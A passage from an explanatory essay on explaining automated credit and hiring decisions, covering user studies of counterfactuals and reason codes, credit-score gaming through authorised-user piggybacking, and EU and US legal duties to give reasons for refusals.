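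In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones (partial η² = 0.11) but predicted the app's decisions no more accurately with them. They were right in 66% of the driving cases and 56% of the chemical ones, where guessing would have given 50%. In the second, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the app's slightly more often after counterfactual explanations (partial η² = 0.03), but counterfactuals did better on only eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did better on six.

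In the other two experiments, with 370 people, the app got every case wrong. Participants saw 16 of these decisions, with explanations that fit the wrong answers, such as that someone would have been over the limit if they had drunk *less*. When they then predicted the app's further decisions about driving, they were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have expected the app to be correct despite the errors they had seen. With the chemicals, about which they had few prior beliefs, they scored 52%. The results were similar when people made their own decisions, and neither type of explanation had an advantage.

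A model that is right often enough for a lender to use can still respond to individual features in strange ways. The model in Cheon and colleagues' study, for example, would have approved an applicant only if the applicant had earned less. People who assume that a model is sensible may not believe an explanation that correctly describes this kind of behavior.

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of disbelief among 252 people who played rejected loan applicants. The model used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the size and term of the loan. Some explanations proposed changes that seemed backwards, such as asking for a larger loan. Participants generally understood what the explanations proposed, but 69 were confused about why those changes would lead to approval. One wrote that "WHY those criteria are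 valid does not make sense", and a few suspected that the system was predatory. This fits Vredenburgh's view that people also need the justification for a rule.

The study mainly compared two types of counterfactual. Half of the participants saw a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The other half saw a range, such as $412 to $1,013, and the model was certain to approve any application with every feature inside its range. Participants then answered 12 questions about which changes would bring approval, whether the model would accept a new application, and which feature of an accepted application left the least room for change. Those who saw ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values, and were also more confident and more satisfied. Understanding did not differ significantly between tables, sentences and diagrams, though people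 answered about two minutes faster with diagrams than with sentences.

Part of this large gap arises because a single value often doesn't contain the answer to the questions. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 reported judging applications by how close they came to those values, which is unreliable because a nearby application can be on the wrong side of the threshold. Real applicants have the same problem, since few will reach exactly the income that a letter mentions. Ranges are therefore clearly better than single values at describing the model. The questions did not test whether people could bring about the changes, or whether they thought the changes would make anyone more likely to repay.

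### Making a plan from an explanation

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) came closer to testing recourse itself. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a simple model added up the stars, weighting each skill differently. Participants chose up to four courses, each worth one star, from a timetable covering three semesters. They earned a bonus if the new application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could reapply sooner. The students needed to reapply soon because they were struggling to pay rent and risked eviction, which the model did not take into account.

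The main experiment compared counterfactuals, which gave the star ratings of the most similar successful application, with reason codes, which ranked the three most important skills. Students could finish the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters if the timetable was convenient, but needed three if it was inconvenient, even though a different combination would have worked in two. Two further experiments compared reason codes with a bar chart of each skill's importance and with a pair of counterfactuals. Each experiment had 100 or 102 participants, who used both kinds of explanation. The last two columns of the table cover successful applications only.

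| Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, convenient timetable | Semesters, inconvenient timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

A single counterfactual was no better than reason codes at getting students accepted, and with the inconvenient timetable, successful students took almost half a semester longer when they had the counterfactual. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely, even when it meant a long wait. Those with reason codes more often worked around the timetable, for example by choosing the second most important skill because its courses started sooner. Barocas and colleagues had warned that advice which ignores the rest of an applicant's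 life can lead them away from a better option, as happened in this experiment.

The experiment doesn't show how often counterfactuals are slower to act on, because the researchers designed the inconvenient timetable to make the counterfactual slow. The task also favored reason codes, since every listed skill could improve and taking a course reliably improved it. In Cheon and colleagues' lending data, though, the top four features often included none that could change the decision on its own. Applications based on reason codes also failed more often in the last experiment (about 28%, against 12% for those based on two counterfactuals), and a student facing eviction might prefer a later success to an early failure.

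Offering two counterfactuals helped most when the options differed. On a third timetable, where one of the two recommended routes could take two semesters, successful students needed an average of 2.13 semesters with two counterfactuals and 2.34 with reason codes. When both routes took three semesters, most participants simply followed one of them. This supports Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's call for varied options.

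Applicants' preferences would be a poor basis for choosing an explanation. In each experiment, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative over reason codes. This was true even when the alternative was the bar chart, which did not significantly raise acceptance and led to slightly slower plans with the inconvenient timetable.

### Showing borrowers their credit scores

All of these experiments used paid participants recruited online, who had no real loan or internship at stake and did not have to carry out their plans. Credit scoring provides evidence about real borrowers because lenders in the United States often show people their scores with a short list of reasons.

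In June 2015 the student lender Sallie Mae began letting customers see their FICO score, which many lenders use to judge credit applications. The web page showed the score and two reason codes, such as a limited credit history or an overdue account. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) studied 406,994 borrowers, all of whom could view the page. A randomly chosen 90% received emails telling them their score was available.

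In the first year, 32% of the borrowers in the main email group looked at the page, 8 percentage points more than in the control group. After a year, the emails had reduced the share of borrowers with a payment at least 30 days late by 0.7 percentage points, or about 4%, and raised the average score by 0.7 points. These averages include many people who never saw their score. For those who looked only because of the emails, Homonoff and colleagues estimate that late payment fell by 9 percentage points and the score rose by 8.2 points. That estimate assumes that the emails worked only by getting people to look, not, for instance, by reminding them that they had a loan to pay.

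Paying on time is close to what lenders are trying to predict, so these borrowers became more creditworthy as their scores rose. Yet they do not seem to have learned how to improve their credit. In a survey of a small subset of borrowers, those who received emails were less likely to overestimate their score, but no better at identifying actions that would make them more creditworthy. Learning that their credit was worse than they thought may have been enough to make some of them more careful.

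The study can't separate the effect of the score from that of the reason codes, although Homonoff and colleagues give evidence that the codes don't explain all of it. Its results also don't transfer directly to recourse, because these borrowers already had loans and the page didn't show them what would get a particular application approved. Still, the study suggests that feedback can lead to some improvement even when the lender has no causal model of the borrower.

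### Renting someone else's credit history

A reason code can also suggest a way to game the model. Someone who learns that their credit history is too short can wait for it to lengthen, or can pay to become an authorised user on someone else's older credit card account. Authorised users may use the card without being liable for the debt. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains that credit bureaus then add the account's entire history to the user's own record, including the years before that person joined.

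From 2007, companies began to sell authorised-user status on strangers' credit accounts, a practice known as piggybacking. The customer pays a fee, part of which goes to a stranger with a good payment record, and is added to the stranger's account. The customer receives neither the card nor the account number, so apart from the fee, their income, debts and habits stay the same. The higher score can get them approved for credit without making them more likely to repay it.

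The loophole came from federal regulations meant to help married women, many of whom had been unable to get credit because lenders reported joint accounts in the husband's name. The regulations required lenders to report accounts on which a spouse was an authorised user, and to consider those accounts when that spouse applied for credit. Lenders generally reported all authorised users without marking which ones were spouses, so scoring models treated them alike. In a national sample of 232,467 credit records, more than a third included at least one authorised-user account.

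Avery and colleagues simulated how people's scores would change if they joined an old account with a good payment record, a practice called piggybacking. The potential gains were large, particularly for people with few accounts or short histories. Because the study simulated these gains rather than observing customers, it doesn't show how many people paid for piggybacking or whether a reason code prompted them to.

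The researchers also rebuilt their scoring model without authorised-user accounts. Most scores barely changed, but the model became slightly less accurate, so these accounts did contain some information about who repays. In this case, at least, a lender could close the loophole with little loss of accuracy. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, kept the accounts in its model but gave them less weight. People who had paid for a stranger's history could then expect less benefit from it. But a husband or wife who has spent years helping to pay the bills on a shared account also benefits less, unless the model can tell the two groups apart.

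## What European Union law requires

Rejected applicants in the European Union may have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive or the AI Act. These laws require decision-makers to explain a decision they have already made, but not to tell applicants how to become more likely to repay a loan or better qualified for a job.

### Decisions that the GDPR covers

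Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to find out whether an organisation has made an automated decision about them. If it has, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The rule applies at least to decisions under Article 22, which a computer makes without human involvement and which have legal or similarly significant effects. People can usually contest such a decision, give their own view and have a human review it.

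The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, which is part of its non-binding preamble. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether the binding articles create a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*).

Lenders often buy credit scores from specialised agencies, which made it harder for loan applicants to get an explanation. The agency could reply that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision, while the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) resolved this problem on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding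 whether to enter into a contract. The agency then counts as a decision-maker and must explain the score to the applicant.

### A refused phone contract

The CJEU ruled on what such an explanation must contain on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused an applicant a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, adds that when the applicant asked Dun & Bradstreet for her score, the company sent her one showing excellent creditworthiness.

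An Austrian court ruled that the company had infringed the GDPR because it had given her neither meaningful information about the logic nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court enforcing the ruling then asked the CJEU what the company had to provide in practice.

The CJEU answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the applicant can understand which of her data it used and how. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), quotes the court's reasoning in a letter to the trade association for financial service providers. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

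This is a duty to give the reasons the model used. A plausible account of what makes people creditworthy would satisfy this duty only if it matched what the company did. The applicant in this case needed the company's actual reasons, because general advice about improving her credit could not have explained why the operator refused her even though her disclosed score was excellent.

The duty is also relevant to the dispute over Shapley values. Interventional scores are the safer choice because a letter based on observational scores could list the applicant's number of bank accounts among the data used, even though the model never receives that number.

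The explanation also has to concern the individual case. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had accepted general information about the weight a model gives to each factor. The Advocate General who advised the CJEU in the SCHUFA case wanted both the general weights and the reasons for the particular result. In the loan example, the general information is that the model counts each dollar of the balance five times as heavily as a dollar of salary. The reasons for this applicant's result are that the salary contributed 75,000 and the balance 125,000, which left the total 25,000 short. Since the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde has told financial firms that a general description will probably not be enough, and that it can fine those that do not comply.

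### How different data would have changed the result

The CJEU added that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the applicant to what extent a variation in the data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, much like the kind Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. The court only suggested it, so a decision-maker may be able to meet the duty in another way.

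The suggestion concerns the data the company took into account, not changes in the applicant's life. The bank in the loan example could therefore give the $100,000 salary without adding that a $10,000 raise would be enough. It could also mention a variation that nobody can bring about, such as being under 60.

Even if the bank gives only a counterfactual about savings, it must tell the applicant which data it used, including age. This partly protects against explanation hacking, but the bank could still place age in the middle of a long list and leave the applicant to guess that it was decisive.

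The CJEU's phrase "would have led" also refers only to how the model responded when the company used it. A bank that gives this information does not undertake to approve an applicant who returns with a balance of $30,000, and the judgment does not prevent it from retraining the model in the meantime. The bank could state in its letter whether it will honour the figure and for how long, but the CJEU did not require this.

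The CJEU required that the explanation enable the applicant to understand and challenge the decision. A counterfactual can help an applicant do this if they suspect an error in the file, but it will seldom prove that the refusal was wrong, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed formally. The GDPR partly makes up for this by letting applicants give their own view, so they can present evidence that the model never received.

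The guidance on the GDPR comes closest to improvement advice where it deals with "envisaged consequences". Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, and that the CJEU cited in its judgment, give the example of a car insurer that sets premiums by monitoring how customers drive. The insurer explains that dangerous driving can raise the premium and gives tips on how to lower it by driving better. Advice like this can lead to both improvement and acceptance, because careful driving lowers the risk that the insurer is trying to predict. But the example only illustrates good practice. The binding text refers to the consequences of the processing, not of what the applicant might do next.

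Under the same guidelines, decision-makers should explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent. This requires a claim about the world, but a pattern in past data could be enough. A bank could point out, for example, that people with larger balances have repaid more often.

### Trade secrets

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also held that national law may not exclude access as a rule when a trade secret is at stake. According to the Datenschutzbehörde, the CJEU found that an Austrian provision that did so was contrary to EU law.

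In *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš calls the judgment a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical information and introduces a burdensome balancing procedure. Few people would go through that procedure over a €10 phone contract. The objection applies less to counterfactuals, because they reveal little of the model. An authority that sees the whole model can also find things that a single applicant can't, such as an age deduction that the bank left out of its letter.

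Franke (2025) suggests treating explanations as a public good and creating an institution to mediate between consumers and scoring companies. This resembles Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts, and applicants would not each have to deal with the same problem alone.

### Consumer loans from November 2026

Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lowers the threshold for an explanation by applying whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. An applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The applicant can also give their view and ask the lender to review the refusal.

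The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026 but do not cover most credit agreements that already existed on that date. Applicants rely on the national laws that implement it. The directive does not cover mortgages, so someone refused a mortgage would have to use another law.

The duty falls on the lender, even if an agency produced the score. A bank that buys scores therefore has to learn enough about them to explain their effect on its decision.

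"Effects on the decision" means what the processing did to the outcome, so Article 18(8) also requires the reasons the model used. It does not mention counterfactuals or advice. The next paragraph requires lenders to refer rejected applicants to debt advice services where relevant. This is close to the fourth position, because the lender gives the reasons and leaves the advice to someone else. It also partly addresses Barocas and colleagues' worry that a lender would recommend whatever makes it the most profit.

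Article 18(3) limits the creditworthiness assessment to relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant who learns from an explanation that the model used something else, such as their contacts on a social network, can object to that without proving that they would repay.

Under Article 18(7), a lender that has made a loan cannot cancel the agreement, or change it to the borrower's detriment, because the lender carried out the creditworthiness assessment incorrectly. This protection does not apply if the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. An applicant who games the assessment by depositing $5,000 borrowed from a relative could therefore rely on the rule if they disclosed the debt, but not if they hid it when the bank asked about it.

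### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists these systems, which include ones used in hiring, education, public benefits and credit scoring. The right applies even if a person makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of what part the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were.

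No explanation of a model can fully describe the model's role in the procedure. A candidate for a programming job would also need to know whether the recruiter followed the model's ranking, overruled it or never looked at it. The reference to "main elements" again raises the difficulty of finding the core reasons. For the older loan applicant, Shapley scores made either age or the bank balance the main reason, depending on the average balance of other applicants. The article uses the plural, so the bank should probably mention both.

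Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers the subject. This is persuasive for ordinary consumer loans but less clear for a mortgage that an employee refuses after consulting a model. The directive excludes mortgages, and the GDPR may not apply if the employee did not rely heavily on the model. Article 86 could fill that gap, and it could be even more useful in hiring, where recruiters often make the final decision.

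The start date of the right in Article 86 is unclear. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the Act became generally applicable. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment to the timetable does not mention it. On a literal reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

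*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the other view, that in practice the right begins with the rules for high-risk systems, on 2 December 2027. One argument for this is that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until that rule applies, it is doubtful whether any system is legally a "high-risk AI system" of the kind that Article 86 covers. A defender of the earlier date could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

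Under the amended Article 111(2), operators of high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III takes effect fall under the Act only if the design of those systems changes significantly from then on. That group includes every high-risk system in use today, so applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, even if the article formally applies already.

A private employer that keeps an older system could stay outside the Act until it significantly changes the design, while public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. If retraining the same kind of model on new data does not count as a significant change, an employer could update its model every year without ever owing candidates an explanation under Article 86.

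The table compares the duties.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Applies at least to fully automated decisions, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Applies even if a person decides | Applies even if a person decides |
| Reasons the model used | Required | Required | Main elements of the decision, and the system's role |
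| Change that would have altered the output | Suggested by the CJEU | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Advice on improving | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| In practice from | Already applies | 20 November 2026 | Probably 2 December 2027 |

### Whether technical explanations are enough

Górski argues that even accurate technical explanations do not meet these duties. Methods such as SHAP mainly serve developers, and a consumer can do little with a list of weights. Górski writes that transparency becomes a "regulatory fiction" if banks can comply by sending such a list.

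The argument rests on a distinction between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts and the applicable law and connect them in an argument, but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired while deciding the case. Górski thinks a bank should likewise set out the facts of the application and the relevant legal and contractual rules, with reasoning that the applicant and a supervisory authority can follow.

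*An uninterpretable right* argues that a legal explanation has to make a decision's causes intelligible and also justify the decision, and that counterfactuals cannot turn a statistical inference into a legitimate reason. It accepts that explanations can help with audits. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law, including product liability and fiduciary duties, and concluded that existing methods did not fully meet these requirements, especially the requirement to describe the model correctly. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed technical explanations of a credit decision to legal experts, who found them hard to understand and lacking in information.

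Górski is right that a list of weights is a poor explanation, and the CJEU's rejection of bare formulas supports this. But a justification can also mislead. A bank's letter about the importance of savings could cite true facts and sensible lending rules, yet omit that the model deducted points for age. A higher court can overturn a judgment if the judge's written reasons fail, but an applicant who refutes the bank's letter gains little if the model's decision was based on something else.

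The CJEU requires a company to describe what it "actually applied", so a justification can add to a true account of the model but can't replace one. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) similarly treats explanation methods as essential for transparency under Article 22 but insufficient without other safeguards.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scored explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties and weighted the scores by how strongly the Act requires each property. For Article 86, SHAP was among the best on faithfulness and robustness, while Anchors and decision trees were the best on simplicity. No method came first on every property. The ranking held when the legal weights were changed. It shows which methods come closest to meeting the requirements, but a high rank does not mean that a court would accept the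 resulting explanation.

In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) propose a method that finds the features that best predict what a model will do in a given case. They report that it meets specific requirements in leading AI regulations. It also works without access to the model, which is useful for outside auditors. This could be a weakness for a bank's own letters, though, because the GDPR requires the bank to say which data it used, and a feature can help predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it.

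*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* finds in its legal analysis that telling people which conclusions an explanation supports could help decision-makers meet the AI Act's transparency duties. This addresses Górski's complaint that consumers cannot interpret the output, but not the demand for a justification. An applicant who knows how to read a counterfactual still doesn't know whether the bank was entitled to consider their age.

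### Publishing the scoring rule

Much of this difficulty disappears if the rule is simple enough to publish. SCHUFA announced such a score in 2025. It adds up points for 12 criteria to give a total between 100 and 999, so that people can work out their own.

In the loan example, disclosing the bank's rule would let applicants check the bank's total against their own records and see that age plays no part. They could also find routes to approval that the bank's letter might omit, such as an extra $5,000 of salary together with an extra $4,000 in the account (5,000 + 5 × 4,000 = 25,000). The CJEU objected to bare formulas that people can't follow, so a short points table with the applicant's own figures filled in would probably satisfy it.

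Even when a score is published, lenders can set their own thresholds and add their own information, so an applicant may know their exact score without knowing whether it is high enough. Applicants also cannot learn from a points table which criteria cause repayment and which are only signs of it.

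## What United States law requires

United States law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. Its strongest duties concern credit, and Congress created them decades before lenders began using machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice containing either the reasons or a statement that they can ask for them. From 1 January 2027, Colorado and California will extend somewhat similar duties to hiring and other decisions.

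### The reasons the lender used

Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons for a refusal "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)." A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

In its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a scoring system may name only factors in that system and must include every one that was a principal reason. In one of the CFPB's examples, the lender has to name the age of an applicant's car if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

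This rule requires a lender's explanation to be faithful to the model. A lender that named a factor its model never used would break the rule, however much that factor affects repayment.

The ban on leaving out principal reasons also protects applicants against explanation hacking. The bank that deducted points for age but mentioned only savings would have to name age if it was a principal reason. (The deduction would be unlawful for applicants aged 62 or over, because the regulation does not let scoring systems count age against them.) A lender could not send a list of responsive features instead of its principal reasons, but it could send both.

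Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant may then have to guess whether a longer or shorter residence would have helped, and could guess wrong if the model responds to the factor in an unexpected way. The lender also doesn't have to say how large a change would have been enough, or justify using the factor. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

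The commentary also covers decisions that combine a model with an employee's judgment. If the lender refuses an application because of the model's score, the reasons it gives must come from the model. If the application passes the model but a loan officer refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is too close to decide the application and the officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review. A lender that uses a large language model to assess applications has the same duty to find out what affected the result, and the explanation the model generates is weak evidence of that.

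### Key factors behind a credit score

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender uses information from an outside source, such as a credit report. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, the lender must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it. The limit is five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit.

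Key factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with a score of 780 out of 850 because the loan is too large for the applicant's income. The key factors might be a short credit history and several recent inquiries. They correctly explain why the score is not higher, but the bank would have refused the loan even if the score were perfect. The CFPB therefore holds that disclosing key factors does not satisfy the ECOA. Mentioning that the lender obtained a credit report is not enough either. If overdue debts in the report led to the refusal, the lender has to say so in the notice.

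Unlike the ECOA, the FCRA gives people a right to dispute inaccurate entries in their records. But neither law requires the lender to tell them what score would have been high enough.

### A notice and advice for the same applicant

A lawful notice can be far from good advice. For example, a hypothetical lender adds up points for four factors and approves anyone who reaches 200. One factor is how many of the last 12 phone bills the applicant paid on time, with 5 points for each. This is an effect variable. People who would repay a loan also tend to pay their phone bills on time, but paying phone bills on time does not make a loan easier to repay.

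| Factor | This applicant | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 65 | 70 | 95 |
| Payments on existing debts | 40 | 48 | 62 |
| Phone bills | 25 | 50 | 45 |
| Time at current address | 35 | 34 | 38 |
| Total | 165 | 202 | 240 |

The CFPB allows lenders to choose the principal reasons by comparing an applicant with those who just passed. This applicant is 25 points behind them on phone bills, 8 on debt payments and 5 on income. If the lender names the two largest gaps, the core of its notice could read:

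> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are your record of paying phone bills and your monthly payments on existing debts.

Appendix C to Part 1002 contains sample forms for the rest of the notice.

Now suppose the lender also has good evidence that people with lower debt payments are more likely to repay *because* those payments are lower. Its advice could read:

> Paying off your store card before you apply again would leave you $150 more each month to put towards a new loan. It would also raise your score from 165 to 180, but you would still need 200.

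The notice has to mention the phone bills because the model scored them, but there is no reason to advise the applicant to pay them on time as a way to become a safer borrower. With $150 more each month, the applicant will probably pay more bills on time anyway, and going from 5 on-time phone bills out of 12 to 9 would add the missing 20 points.

An applicant who took the notice as advice might do something else. They could put the phone bill on automatic payment and let the electricity bill, which the lender doesn't score, go unpaid instead. After a year the phone bills would be worth 60 points and the total would be

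65 + 40 + 60 + 35 = 200,

so the lender would approve a loan to someone whose finances were no better. The advice can also go beyond the model. A smaller loan would be easier to repay, and the lender could recommend one, but it could not list "amount requested" among its reasons because that is not one of the factors it scored.

### Choosing the principal reasons

The CFPB also allows the lender to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants. For the same model, application and decision, the gaps are then 30 points for income, 22 for debt payments, 20 for phone bills and 3 for time at the address. A notice with two reasons would name income and debt payments, so the applicant would not learn that phone bills counted.

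Both comparisons are reasonable. Comparing the applicant with people who just passed shows what separates the applicant from approval, while comparing them with everyone shows what is unusual about their application. Since the regulation lets the lender choose, a lender that would rather not mention phone bills can lawfully pick the comparison that leaves them out. Requiring lenders to name the comparison group, or to use the same one every time, would make this harder.

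The choice of attribution method raises the same problem. For a points system like this one, the comparison with all applicants gives the interventional Shapley scores with the signs reversed. Observational Shapley scores are riskier because they could lead the lender to name a factor it did not score, which the commentary forbids.

A more complicated model has no column of points, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. The lender has to use an attribution method and show that its results are "substantially similar" to those of one of the CFPB's two methods. Those two methods can disagree, as they do here, so lenders have considerable latitude in meeting the test. FinRegLab (2026), a financial technology research organisation, describes how lenders can check whether an explanation technique is reliable in their setting. Such a check can show that the technique describes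 the model correctly, but not which comparison group the applicant would have wanted.

### Federal guidance on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Lee (2025), in testimony to Congress, quotes 2023 guidance in which the CFPB repeated that lenders "must use specific and accurate reasons".

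The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, when it withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. The status of the 2023 guidance is less clear. The duty remains in either case, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the commentary still requires lenders to give the reasons they actually used. There is no exception for lenders that can't identify those reasons. The withdrawal removed a plain statement of how the rule applies to complex models, and may have led some lenders to expect less enforcement.

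Consumer groups have therefore asked mainly for enforcement of the existing rule. NCLC (2026) wants lawmakers and regulators to hold lenders accountable for explaining refusals. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that a model is not ready for use if the lender cannot explain why it denied someone credit.

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The title of the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is the agency's new term for AI, adopted following an executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the OCC's position that the technology does not change a bank's legal obligations, but that its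 complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, and it treats explainability as one of many factors in judging how risky a use is.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets criticised the framework for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons. The framework doesn't change the duty to give reasons, so the criticism is strongest as a complaint about priorities. Few applicants can check whether the stated reasons match the model if examiners don't.

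The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An adverse action notice does little to reveal this. Even when "rental history" is the true and specific reason for a refusal, an individual applicant can't tell whether the model uses it as a proxy for race. A regulator can find out by comparing many applicants.

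### Colorado's law

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act applies from 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*). The new act covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as employment, housing and health care.

When such a decision goes against someone, the decision-maker must give them a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The person can also request the personal data the system used, correct factual errors in it, and ask for meaningful human review. The summary mentions no duty to explain what change would have altered the output or how the person could improve.

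An employer could truthfully describe a system's role, by writing that software ranked the candidates and a recruiter interviewed the top 20, without giving the reasons a particular candidate came 300th. The Act leaves it to the attorney general to clarify what the disclosure must contain. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) published proposed rules in August 2026, and MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that these would require the principal reasons for the outcome, and that a general reference to internal policies would not be enough. The rules would apply a standard close to Regulation B's to job candidates.

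The attorney general must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027, but they were still an interim draft when the department held a public hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have almost no time to comply, and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules appear. The department has offered only to focus early enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

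On the other side, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill calls for more detail in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill points out that a candidate who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer writes that it found four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, the candidate can check the record, ask whether the employer applied the criterion properly, or question its inferences.

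Thornhill also distinguishes correcting data from challenging an inference, which matters when a model uses effect variables. Suppose a company rejects a programmer for low activity on GitHub. If the company looked at the wrong account, the programmer can have the data corrected. But if the account shows little activity because all of the programmer's code belongs to a former employer, the data are accurate, and the company's mistake is concluding that the programmer lacks skill.

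Human review is the remedy for that. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the system. The reviewer must also have access to the system's inputs, its limitations and the principal factors behind its output. Such a reviewer could look at the programmer's references and work samples, the kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues found could justify overturning a decision. However, the right applies only to the extent that review is commercially reasonable, and an employer that rejects 10,000 candidates a year may argue that reviewing most of those rejections is not.

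### California's rules

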